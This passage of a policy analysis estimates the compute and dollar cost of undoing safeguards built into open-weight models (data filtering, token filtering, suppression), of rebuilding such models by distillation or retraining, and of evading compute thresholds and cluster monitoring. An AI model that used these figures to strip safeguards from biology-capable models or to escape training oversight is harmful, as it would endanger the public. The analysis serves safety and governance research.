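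They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and checked at intervals whether each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The hardest ability to restore was predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations took about a third as much compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was much smaller than the gain.

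These prices exclude the cost of finding data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For the same reason, developers who filter protein data cannot rely on scarce data to slow an attacker down. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

### Filtering single tokens

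A filter that removes whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document, and models can learn from such fragments. Earlier research found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

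They first labelled a sample of tokens as medical or not, using a tool that breaks down a larger model's internal activity into recognisable features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data. In one version of the method, the new model receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never receives the original.

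The best-known result is a "compute slowdown" of 7,000 times, meaning that the largest model trained with the stricter version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. These figures measure what the model knows on release, before anyone tries to teach it more.

Rathi and Radford measured resistance to fine-tuning separately, by counting how many tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and these numbers are much smaller. They compared the results with RMU, a common unlearning method that makes a model's internal handling of the unwanted subject more random. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the model trained with the stricter token filter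 needed 13 times as many. Token filtering was therefore about nine times as resistant as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large.

The gap probably exists because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the original training. The filtered model has already learned English and a good deal of biology, so fine-tuning can concentrate on medical text, which is only a small part of ordinary pretraining data. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that an attack takes 7,000 times as much compute.

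### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering normally discards the dangerous documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them as examples of what the model should not learn. They too used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material, removing the most medical fifth of a collection of web text and training models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

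This reversed training, known as gradient ascent, tends to damage a finished model's other abilities, but the damage was limited when it was used during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is because the ordinary steps keep reinforcing useful predictions while the reversed steps weaken the medical ones. None of the six alternatives they tried on a small model gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

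Training software keeps a running record of recent adjustments to the model and uses it to shape the next one. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared a record, the model looked extremely bad at medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra weakness disappeared in the first few steps of an attack. With separate records, the model looked less bad at medicine but was at least as hard to retrain. As with the 7,000-fold slowdown, a model's apparent ignorance is a poor guide to the difficulty of retraining it.

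At 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. Its general performance was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, though it did somewhat worse at biology.

In absolute terms, though, 2.09 million tokens is tiny. Fine-tuning a model of this size on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one H100, and costs about four cents.

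Suppression did last longer on medical questions than on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi ran the attack for about eight times as long as the suppressed model needed to match the unfiltered model on text. Even then, the suppressed model did worse on the questions than a model that had only been filtered and had gone through the same attack.

### Removal cost as a share of pretraining

Expressing each attack as a share of pretraining makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. Each token costs about the same to process in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the calculation needs only token counts:

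share of pretraining = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

Maiwald and colleagues report the compute needed for recovery of the protein model in FLOP, so pretraining compute has to be in FLOP too. It is 6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens, or about 5,670 exaFLOP. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, which comes to 20.6 billion tokens for their largest model.

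| Safeguard and model | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | Share | What the fine-tuning achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, 6.9B language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | 550 billion tokens | 0.055% | Length of the attack; no stated point of full recovery |
| Filtering, 3B protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 14–24 exaFLOP | 5,670 exaFLOP | 0.25–0.42% | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins |
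| Filtering, 1B language model (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.10 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers |
| Filtering and suppression, 1B language model (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.09 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.010% | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers |

The rows in the table can't be ranked against each other because their recovery targets differ. Three rows are for filtering alone, and their shares range from 0.0005 to 0.42 percent, a more than 800-fold difference. Some of that difference probably comes from the subject matter. A model trained on a lot of English and biology has already learned much of what it needs to predict a medical paper, while viral proteins have their own patterns. The DETER figures are also for the point at which a model first matched the unfiltered one on a single measure,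 and the model's answers to medical questions may take longer to recover.

Even a model that matches the unfiltered one may not be dangerous. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got only 43 percent of the harder-to-guess questions right. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the full set, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. Understandably, none of these studies measured the cost of restoring an ability to cause real harm.

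Still, an attacker can remove the safeguard with at most about 1/240 of the compute used for pretraining, the highest share in the table.

### Does resistance grow with model size?

If the compute needed to remove safeguards grew quickly with model size, the largest models might be much better protected than these small ones. The evidence on this conflicts. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the targeted capability. By this measure, both filtering and unlearning became easier to undo as models grew, but unlearning weakened faster, so filtering's advantage increased.

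Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. The compute needed for recovery rose with model size: it was below 0.04 exaFLOP at 35 million parameters, 0.29 to 0.44 at 150 million, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Filtering left the larger models further behind their unfiltered versions, and this outweighed their faster learning per step, which the researchers had expected to reduce the number of tokens needed. They report that the share of pretraining needed for recovery also rises with size.

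The results disagree partly because the two groups allocated pretraining data differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more of it, roughly in proportion to their size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the protein models grew more than fourfold, and the number of tokens needed for recovery rose by roughly two to four times. If the pretraining data had also grown more than fourfold and nothing else had changed, recovery tokens would have fallen slightly as a share of pretraining tokens. The rise may also level off. At 650 million parameters the share was about a third of a percent, within the range of 0.25 to 0.42 percent measured at 3 billion.

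Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models proportionally more data. With filtering alone, the tokens needed for recovery stayed at around 100,000 as the models grew ninefold, so the share fell by a factor of about 12. With suppression, the number rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million, and the share fell only from 0.017 to 0.010 percent. Suppression therefore held up much better than filtering as models grew. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for their largest model to protect its general performance.

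In both studies, the dollar cost does rise with model size, if only because a larger model needs more computation for each token. That cost determines who can afford an attack. The cost as a share of pretraining shows how close removing the safeguards comes to the cost of training the model again, and so whether monitoring large training runs could add anything.

Nobody has tested filtering in this way on a model with more than 7 billion parameters or with a modern amount of pretraining data. Qwen3-8B is only slightly larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but Alibaba trained it on about 65 times as many tokens. If a filter on Qwen3-8B took the same number of tokens to undo as in those models, the attack would still cost about $60. If it took the same share of pretraining, 0.055 percent, the attack would cost about $2,600 at $4 per H100-hour. The protein study gives some reason to expect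 a cost above $60, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept growing throughout pretraining.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the same kind of estimate gives about $11,000 at DETER's share of 0.01 percent and about $450,000 at the protein model's highest share of 0.42 percent. These figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate across a hundredfold or more in model size, and they will fall as compute gets cheaper. But they suggest that existing safeguards might be too expensive for most individuals to remove from a very large model, though not for a company or a well-funded group.

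A fixed share would also require an implausible amount of dangerous text. For Qwen3-8B, 0.055 percent of pretraining is about 20 billion tokens. The WMDP biology papers contain roughly 150 million, so the attacker would need about 130 times as much text or would have to train on the same papers repeatedly. Either the model would recover on a much smaller share, or the attacker would run out of good text long before running out of money. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning on it.

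## What does it cost to rebuild the capability instead?

Training a mid-sized open-weight model from random weights costs a few million dollars in rented computing time, and the largest open models cost tens or hundreds of millions. But an attacker rarely needs to start from random weights, because an older open model, a stronger model to copy from, or a small specialised model may supply much of the same ability for thousands of dollars. The cheapest of these options limits what tamper resistance can achieve, and all of them are getting cheaper.

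### The final training run

Denain and Wu (2026) use a short formula to convert the size of a training run into dollars. Their article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed (its utilisation), and that a chip with the same peak speed as an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP costs from about $1.2 million (at 35 percent and $1.50) to about $5.6 million (at 15 percent and $3.00). At the 40 percent utilisation and $4 an hour used above for removal costs, it costs $2.8 million.

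Evo 2 makes a good test case because biosecurity researchers worry about its misuse and its developers have published nearly everything about it. It works like a language model but predicts DNA letters instead of words. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report training the full 40-billion-parameter version on 9.3 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

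*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that training Evo 2 cost about $10 million, which fits the reported hardware use. NVIDIA reports that the developers used 2,048 H100s, and AIwire's *Cracking Biology's Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025) reports that training took several months. If training took three months, it used 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $10 million at about $2.25 an hour.

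The table applies Denain and Wu's range to other models. The compute figure for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and the figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from Erben and colleagues. The rest follow from the developers' parameter and token counts.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 3B protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | $7,000–32,000 |
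| Evo 2, 7B version | 1.0 × 10²³ | $120,000–560,000 |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6–7.3 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.0–9.5 million |
| Evo 2, 40B version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.6–12 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | $4.8–22 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | $49–230 million |

### What else a rebuilder pays for

Developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose figures became public when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

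If the same shares held for a copy of Evo 2, a $10 million final run would imply a total computing bill of $44 million to $104 million. That is probably too high, because a copier already knows what worked. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a more encouraging case for copiers, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

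Evo 2 would be even easier to rebuild, because Brixi and colleagues released the training code and a dataset of 8.8 trillion DNA letters. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, and confirmed that the model predicts such viruses poorly. An attacker rebuilding the model would have to add those viruses to the dataset, but the weights are also public, so an attacker would more likely fine-tune them on viral DNA.

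The rental price already includes the hardware. Buying 2,048 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million before networking, power and a building. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, so ten of them would cost $1 million to $3.5 million a year. A team that rented its chips, followed Evo 2's published recipe and made few mistakes might therefore finish for about $15 million, but one that had to work out its own recipe could spend several times as much.

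### Starting from an older open model

An attacker can avoid nearly all of this by starting with one of the thousands of uncensored models already on Hugging Face. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by four months on average. The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. That is already enough to do damage, since GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

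A safeguard on a new open model therefore protects only the capabilities that existing unprotected models lack. If the new model is four months ahead of them, even a perfect safeguard leaves an attacker only four months behind. The protection lasts longer if other developers also adopt durable safeguards or stop releasing weights, because no better unprotected model is then released.

The attacker can also train the older model further. The recovery experiments in the previous section roughly indicate how much training this would take, because they also taught a missing subject to a model that already had general skills. If nobody filtered the older model's training data, it may already know the subject. But general ability is harder to add than knowledge. A few million tokens of biology papers can teach a model more biology, but they won't make it much better at planning a long project or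 correcting its own mistakes.

### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation can supply some of that general ability. Epoch AI describes several of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models that were trained on DeepSeek's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. On a mathematics test, they scored 94.3 and 97.3 percent, respectively.

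About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. For a 32-billion-parameter model the training comes to:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At the prices above, that costs between $900 and $4,300, and it takes roughly one five-thousandth of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. The dollar figure excludes the cost of generating the answers and what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the older model.

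Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests that distillation cuts the compute needed by several times when the student has to match its teacher on many subjects, and by much more for narrow skills. Small students also lose a lot of ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 33.8 percent on GPQA, and according to the article, a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably couldn't keep the same broad abilities. Learning to reason in many settings also seems to take trial-and-error training on top of distillation.

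An attacker is also limited by the choice of teacher, because a student model can learn only what its teacher's outputs contain. A closed model may refuse to discuss weapons, and an open model trained on filtered data may never have learned about them. In the language experiment by Lee and colleagues, a student that imitated English-only outputs did not learn the Korean hidden in its teacher's weights.

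But an attacker could get the dangerous knowledge and the general ability from different models. They could take an older, unfiltered model that knows the subject and train it on a newer model's answers to harmless questions. Making the newer model resistant to fine-tuning wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker runs it without changing its weights. It's unclear how well this would work for weapons, since the measured gains are on mathematics and science tests.

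Companies already distil at a much larger scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that these could have supplied 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the 4 billion above.

### Training a small model for one domain

Some dangerous abilities do not need a general model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. At current prices, that much computing costs between $120 and $560, about as much as removing the best published safeguard from a 7-billion-parameter language model.

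Tamper resistance can add only a little protection to models like this, because training them from scratch is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most $79 of computing to restore what filtering had removed from their largest protein model. Even a perfect safeguard could raise an attacker's cost only to the $7,000 to $32,000 needed to train the same model with viral proteins included, and most of the sequences are public.

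Compute is often not the hard part of building a specialised model. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* argues that success depends more on having the right training data and framing the problem well. That favours attackers who are already experts, who are also best able to use the result. A protein model can predict what a mutation does, but it can't explain to a beginner how to grow a virus or why an experiment failed. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. Rebuilding an assistant that could help a novice is much more expensive, so the ceiling is much higher.

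### Staying above $10,000 for three years

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives two yearly rates at which these prices could fall. The slower rate, 1.4-fold, counts only better hardware, while the faster, 4.2-fold, also includes a threefold gain from better algorithms. The hardware rate agrees with the doubling roughly every two years that Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips.

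At the faster rate, Evo 2's $10 million cost falls to $100,000 in 3.2 years and to $10,000 in 4.8 years. (The essay gives slightly longer times, about four and six years.) With hardware progress alone, the cost takes nearly 14 years to fall to $100,000.

The essay then supposes that defenders need three years to prepare, and that the attacker they want to keep out has $10,000. Costs fall 74-fold over three years, so the safeguard has to start out much stronger:

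$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

This figure, which the essay rounds to $700,000, is about 3,700 times its $200 estimate for removing the best published safeguard. Even if only hardware improves, removal has to cost about $27,000 today, or 137 times that estimate.

Larger models could close some of this gap if removal costs rise fast enough with size. The essay assumes that removal cost is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some power k. For the cost to rise from $200 at 7 billion parameters to $740,000 at 700 billion, k would have to be about 1.8. If only hardware progress is counted, k would have to be about 1.1. The essay reports no measurements of k, but the protein results in the previous section imply a value between 1.2 and 1.5. If that range held for language models up to 700 billion parameters, which is a big assumption, a filter might survive the slower decline from hardware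 progress alone but not the faster one.

The essay assumes that the cost of removing a safeguard falls as fast as the cost of rebuilding the capability, so its $700,000 target for removal is probably higher than necessary. Someone who already holds a fixed set of weights can benefit from better fine-tuning data and methods, but not from a better model architecture. If removal gets cheaper only as fast as hardware does, a safeguard that costs $27,000 to remove today will still cost $10,000 to remove in three years.

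The larger figure applies to rebuilding. A model that costs $740,000 to rebuild today will cost $10,000 to rebuild in three years, and no safeguard can then keep the attacker's cost above $10,000. A developer who wants three years of protection against this attacker therefore has to meet both conditions. Evo 2, which costs $10 million to rebuild, easily meets the second, but the 3-billion-parameter protein model already fails it.

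### Newer estimates of progress

Everything above depends on the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and estimates of that gain now differ enormously. Several are close to threefold, including three collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a gain of about threefold by tracking the cost of running open models of a given quality and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That last figure is for running models, and the gain for training may be different.

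Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an even higher estimate. It tracked the smallest amount of compute that anyone had used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The article's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

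MIRI's measure is more relevant here than most because it estimates how fast others can catch up with an existing capability. The older threefold figure covers only pretraining and models released up to 2023. But the method is noisy. In the full results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall in compute needed ranges from about 2-fold at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another, and a commenter argued that this spread makes the method unreliable. Later models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks.

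The same commenter still thought the threefold figure was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The commenter forecast that within a year someone would match its score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly 13-fold reduction.

The table repeats the essay's three-year calculation at several rates, each multiplied by 1.4 for hardware.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Fall in rebuild cost over three years | Rebuild cost needed today to stay above $10,000 |
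|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold | $27,000 |
| 2.23-fold | 30-fold | $300,000 |
| 3-fold | 74-fold | $740,000 |
| 10-fold | 2,700-fold | $27 million |
| 20-fold | 22,000-fold | $220 million |

At the rates in the last two rows, Evo 2 would not last three years. But there is good reason to doubt that those rates apply to it, because they come from language models and nobody has shown that DNA models improve as quickly. The fast rates also partly reflect distillation, so applying a tenfold yearly decline and then subtracting a further saving for distillation would count some of that saving twice.

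Epoch AI takes the 2.23-fold rate from experiments that compared a modern language model design with an older one. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000. If progress generally helps large runs more than small ones, someone with $10,000 benefits less than a large company does, and costs at the bottom of the range will fall more slowly than the averages suggest. This is only a possibility, because the extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

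### How a training threshold ages

Cheaper training also weakens any rule that applies above a fixed number of FLOP. Only algorithmic progress matters for this, since cheaper hardware changes the price of an operation and not how many operations a capability takes:

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ (yearly gain)ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and an authority sets its training threshold at that level.

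| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |

At a threefold annual gain, the threshold is ten times too high after about two years and a hundred times too high after about four. If hardware also improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, training that would cost $12 million to $56 million today would cost between $30,000 and $140,000 about four years from now.

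The authority could lower the threshold to keep up, but would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year, and each cut would bring in more ordinary projects. A fixed threshold will still cover the largest runs, and more of them as companies spend more. It therefore works reasonably well for finding whoever is training the most powerful models, but steadily less well for finding people who want to repeat something that was possible four years ago.

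Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* draws the same distinction between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Helping a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed capability, and it doesn't become safer when better models appear. Toner compares controlling it to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first only have to watch large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

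### Buying time

If rebuilding keeps getting cheaper, tamper resistance and monitoring can only delay the spread of a capability. Toner thinks a delay is worth having, and argues this in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who plan to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and proposes that governments and companies use it to strengthen their defences. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, build systems to detect outbreaks early and help power companies secure their networks.

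Pilz and colleagues explain this by two effects of falling costs. More people can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else has a "critical period" to prepare before it spreads. Publishing the weights of an unprotected model ends that period at once.

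The delay that a high rebuild cost provides follows from the numbers above:

years of delay = ln(rebuild cost ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

An attacker with a $100,000 budget would have to wait 3.2 years to afford a rebuild that costs $10 million today, if costs fall 4.2-fold a year. If they fall 14-fold a year, which is the tenfold estimate with hardware included, the delay is 1.7 years. A safeguard preserves this delay only if the cost of removing it stays above the attacker's budget for that whole time.

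The added delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost, so making a rebuild much more expensive adds a modest amount of time. An authority that stopped half of all illicit training runs would double the expected cost of a successful one, as shown earlier, and add about six months at the 4.2-fold rate. Stopping nine in ten would add 19 months. At the 14-fold rate, the delays would be about three and ten months.

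Others who favour adaptation doubt that controls on AI can do much more than this. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which capabilities spread gets harder as the number of advanced developers grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were very costly, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips can be a similar bottleneck, but only for capabilities that require many of them.

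One reply is that the buffer may be too short to use. Open models are now about four months behind closed ones, while building early-warning systems for outbreaks takes years. Toner concedes that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. A commenter on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology accepted the case for resilience but thought some of these windows would be difficult and that interim limits on the spread of models might be necessary very soon. Toner opposes indefinite control but supports limited delays, such as keeping the most capable models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent.

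Preparation also works better against some dangers than others. Software companies can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn, even a very capable protein model may not yield a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They conclude that governments may have to restrict such capabilities early. One reader who replied to Toner went further and asked why, if countries can coordinate at all, they should not slow AI development itself to give society longer to adapt.

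Durable safeguards would take time to invent and adopt. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* considers what happens if that takes two years. At the essay's rate of decline, the cost of rebuilding Evo 2 would fall from $10 million to about $570,000 before the first protected model came out. A single developer who declined to use the safeguard could still give attackers a way around it.

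## Which training runs would monitoring catch?

Current monitoring would catch large training runs that companies report themselves. Satellites would also probably find any site with 10,000 or more H100s that its owner had not tried to hide. Most of the rebuilds in the previous section would escape both, since 1,000 H100s can train a copy of Evo 2 or Qwen3-8B in about two months. Tampering is even harder to detect. Under the strictest draft limit on fine-tuning, removing a safeguard from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would break the rule only once it used 1 percent of that compute, and the highest share anyone has measured is 0.42 percent.

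### Training and cluster thresholds

A training threshold requires people to report runs above a certain size or, in some proposals, bans those runs. A cluster threshold does the same for linked hardware. Neither helps an authority find people who ignore the rules.

The lowest limits in the table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip.

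| Rule | What it covers | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a general-purpose model | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training any model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Owning a cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
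| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | Modifying another developer's model | One third of the original training compute | Published in July 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | Training a new model | Report above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | Fine-tuning a model that predates the treaty | Report above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²³ | Proposal |
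| Scher and colleagues | Keeping a cluster outside a monitored site | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

The two laws in force target frontier models. Of the models priced in the previous section, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold, and none exceeds California's. This narrow coverage is partly deliberate. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

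The American order came closest to covering the models that worry biosecurity researchers. It applied from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Its biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered the full version of Evo 2. The smaller version was almost exactly at the threshold, and the 3-billion-parameter protein model was far below it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a separate threshold for biological models.

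Rules also differ in how they count fine-tuning. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds the compute of any later fine-tuning to that of the original run. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, counted the same way, and for a distilled model it also includes the compute used to train the teacher. Counting this way would treat a copy of a large model as a large model even if making the copy took little compute. But an authority would need to know which model the copier had started from or learned from, and someone evading the rule would not disclose that.

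Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would count fine-tuning separately. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give officials access to its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

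Scher and colleagues wrote the fine-tuning limit with open weights in mind. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of the weights were already public. They think that nobody can stop people from using those models, but that a treaty could stop people from making large modifications. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would hold back someone trying to make an old model much more capable. It would hardly affect someone who only wanted to remove the model's safeguards, since this takes very little compute for the models already public.

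Other treaty proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give numbers, and their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a number for fine-tuning.

Cluster thresholds vary even more. The American order set its threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre would require a licence at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000, and a plan called *A Narrow Path* would require one at 10¹⁷, or about 100. The American threshold was too high to help catch an unreported run, because a company with 90,000 H100s could have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about a month without having to register the cluster.

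Someone who stayed below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents could train a small model freely but would need two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take 7.3 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, and they expect even this limit to be difficult to enforce.

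### Developers' reports and cloud records

Reports from developers are the main kind of monitoring in force today. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of it becoming clear that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest treating it as clear once the developer commits hardware to pretraining. This usually happens a few days to two weeks before training starts, when the developer has a good estimate of the total compute but has not yet used most of it.

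A regulator can check a developer's report by comparing estimates of the training compute. One comes from the number of parameters and training tokens, another from the number of chips and how long they ran, and a third can come from energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Because the developer supplies all the numbers, it could pass this check by falsifying them consistently.

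A regulator could estimate an unreported model's training compute from its test scores. This might expose a company that rebuilt a model and published it, but the regulator couldn't test a model that a terrorist group kept private. Distillation would also make the estimate too high, because a distilled model scores better than its own training compute would suggest.

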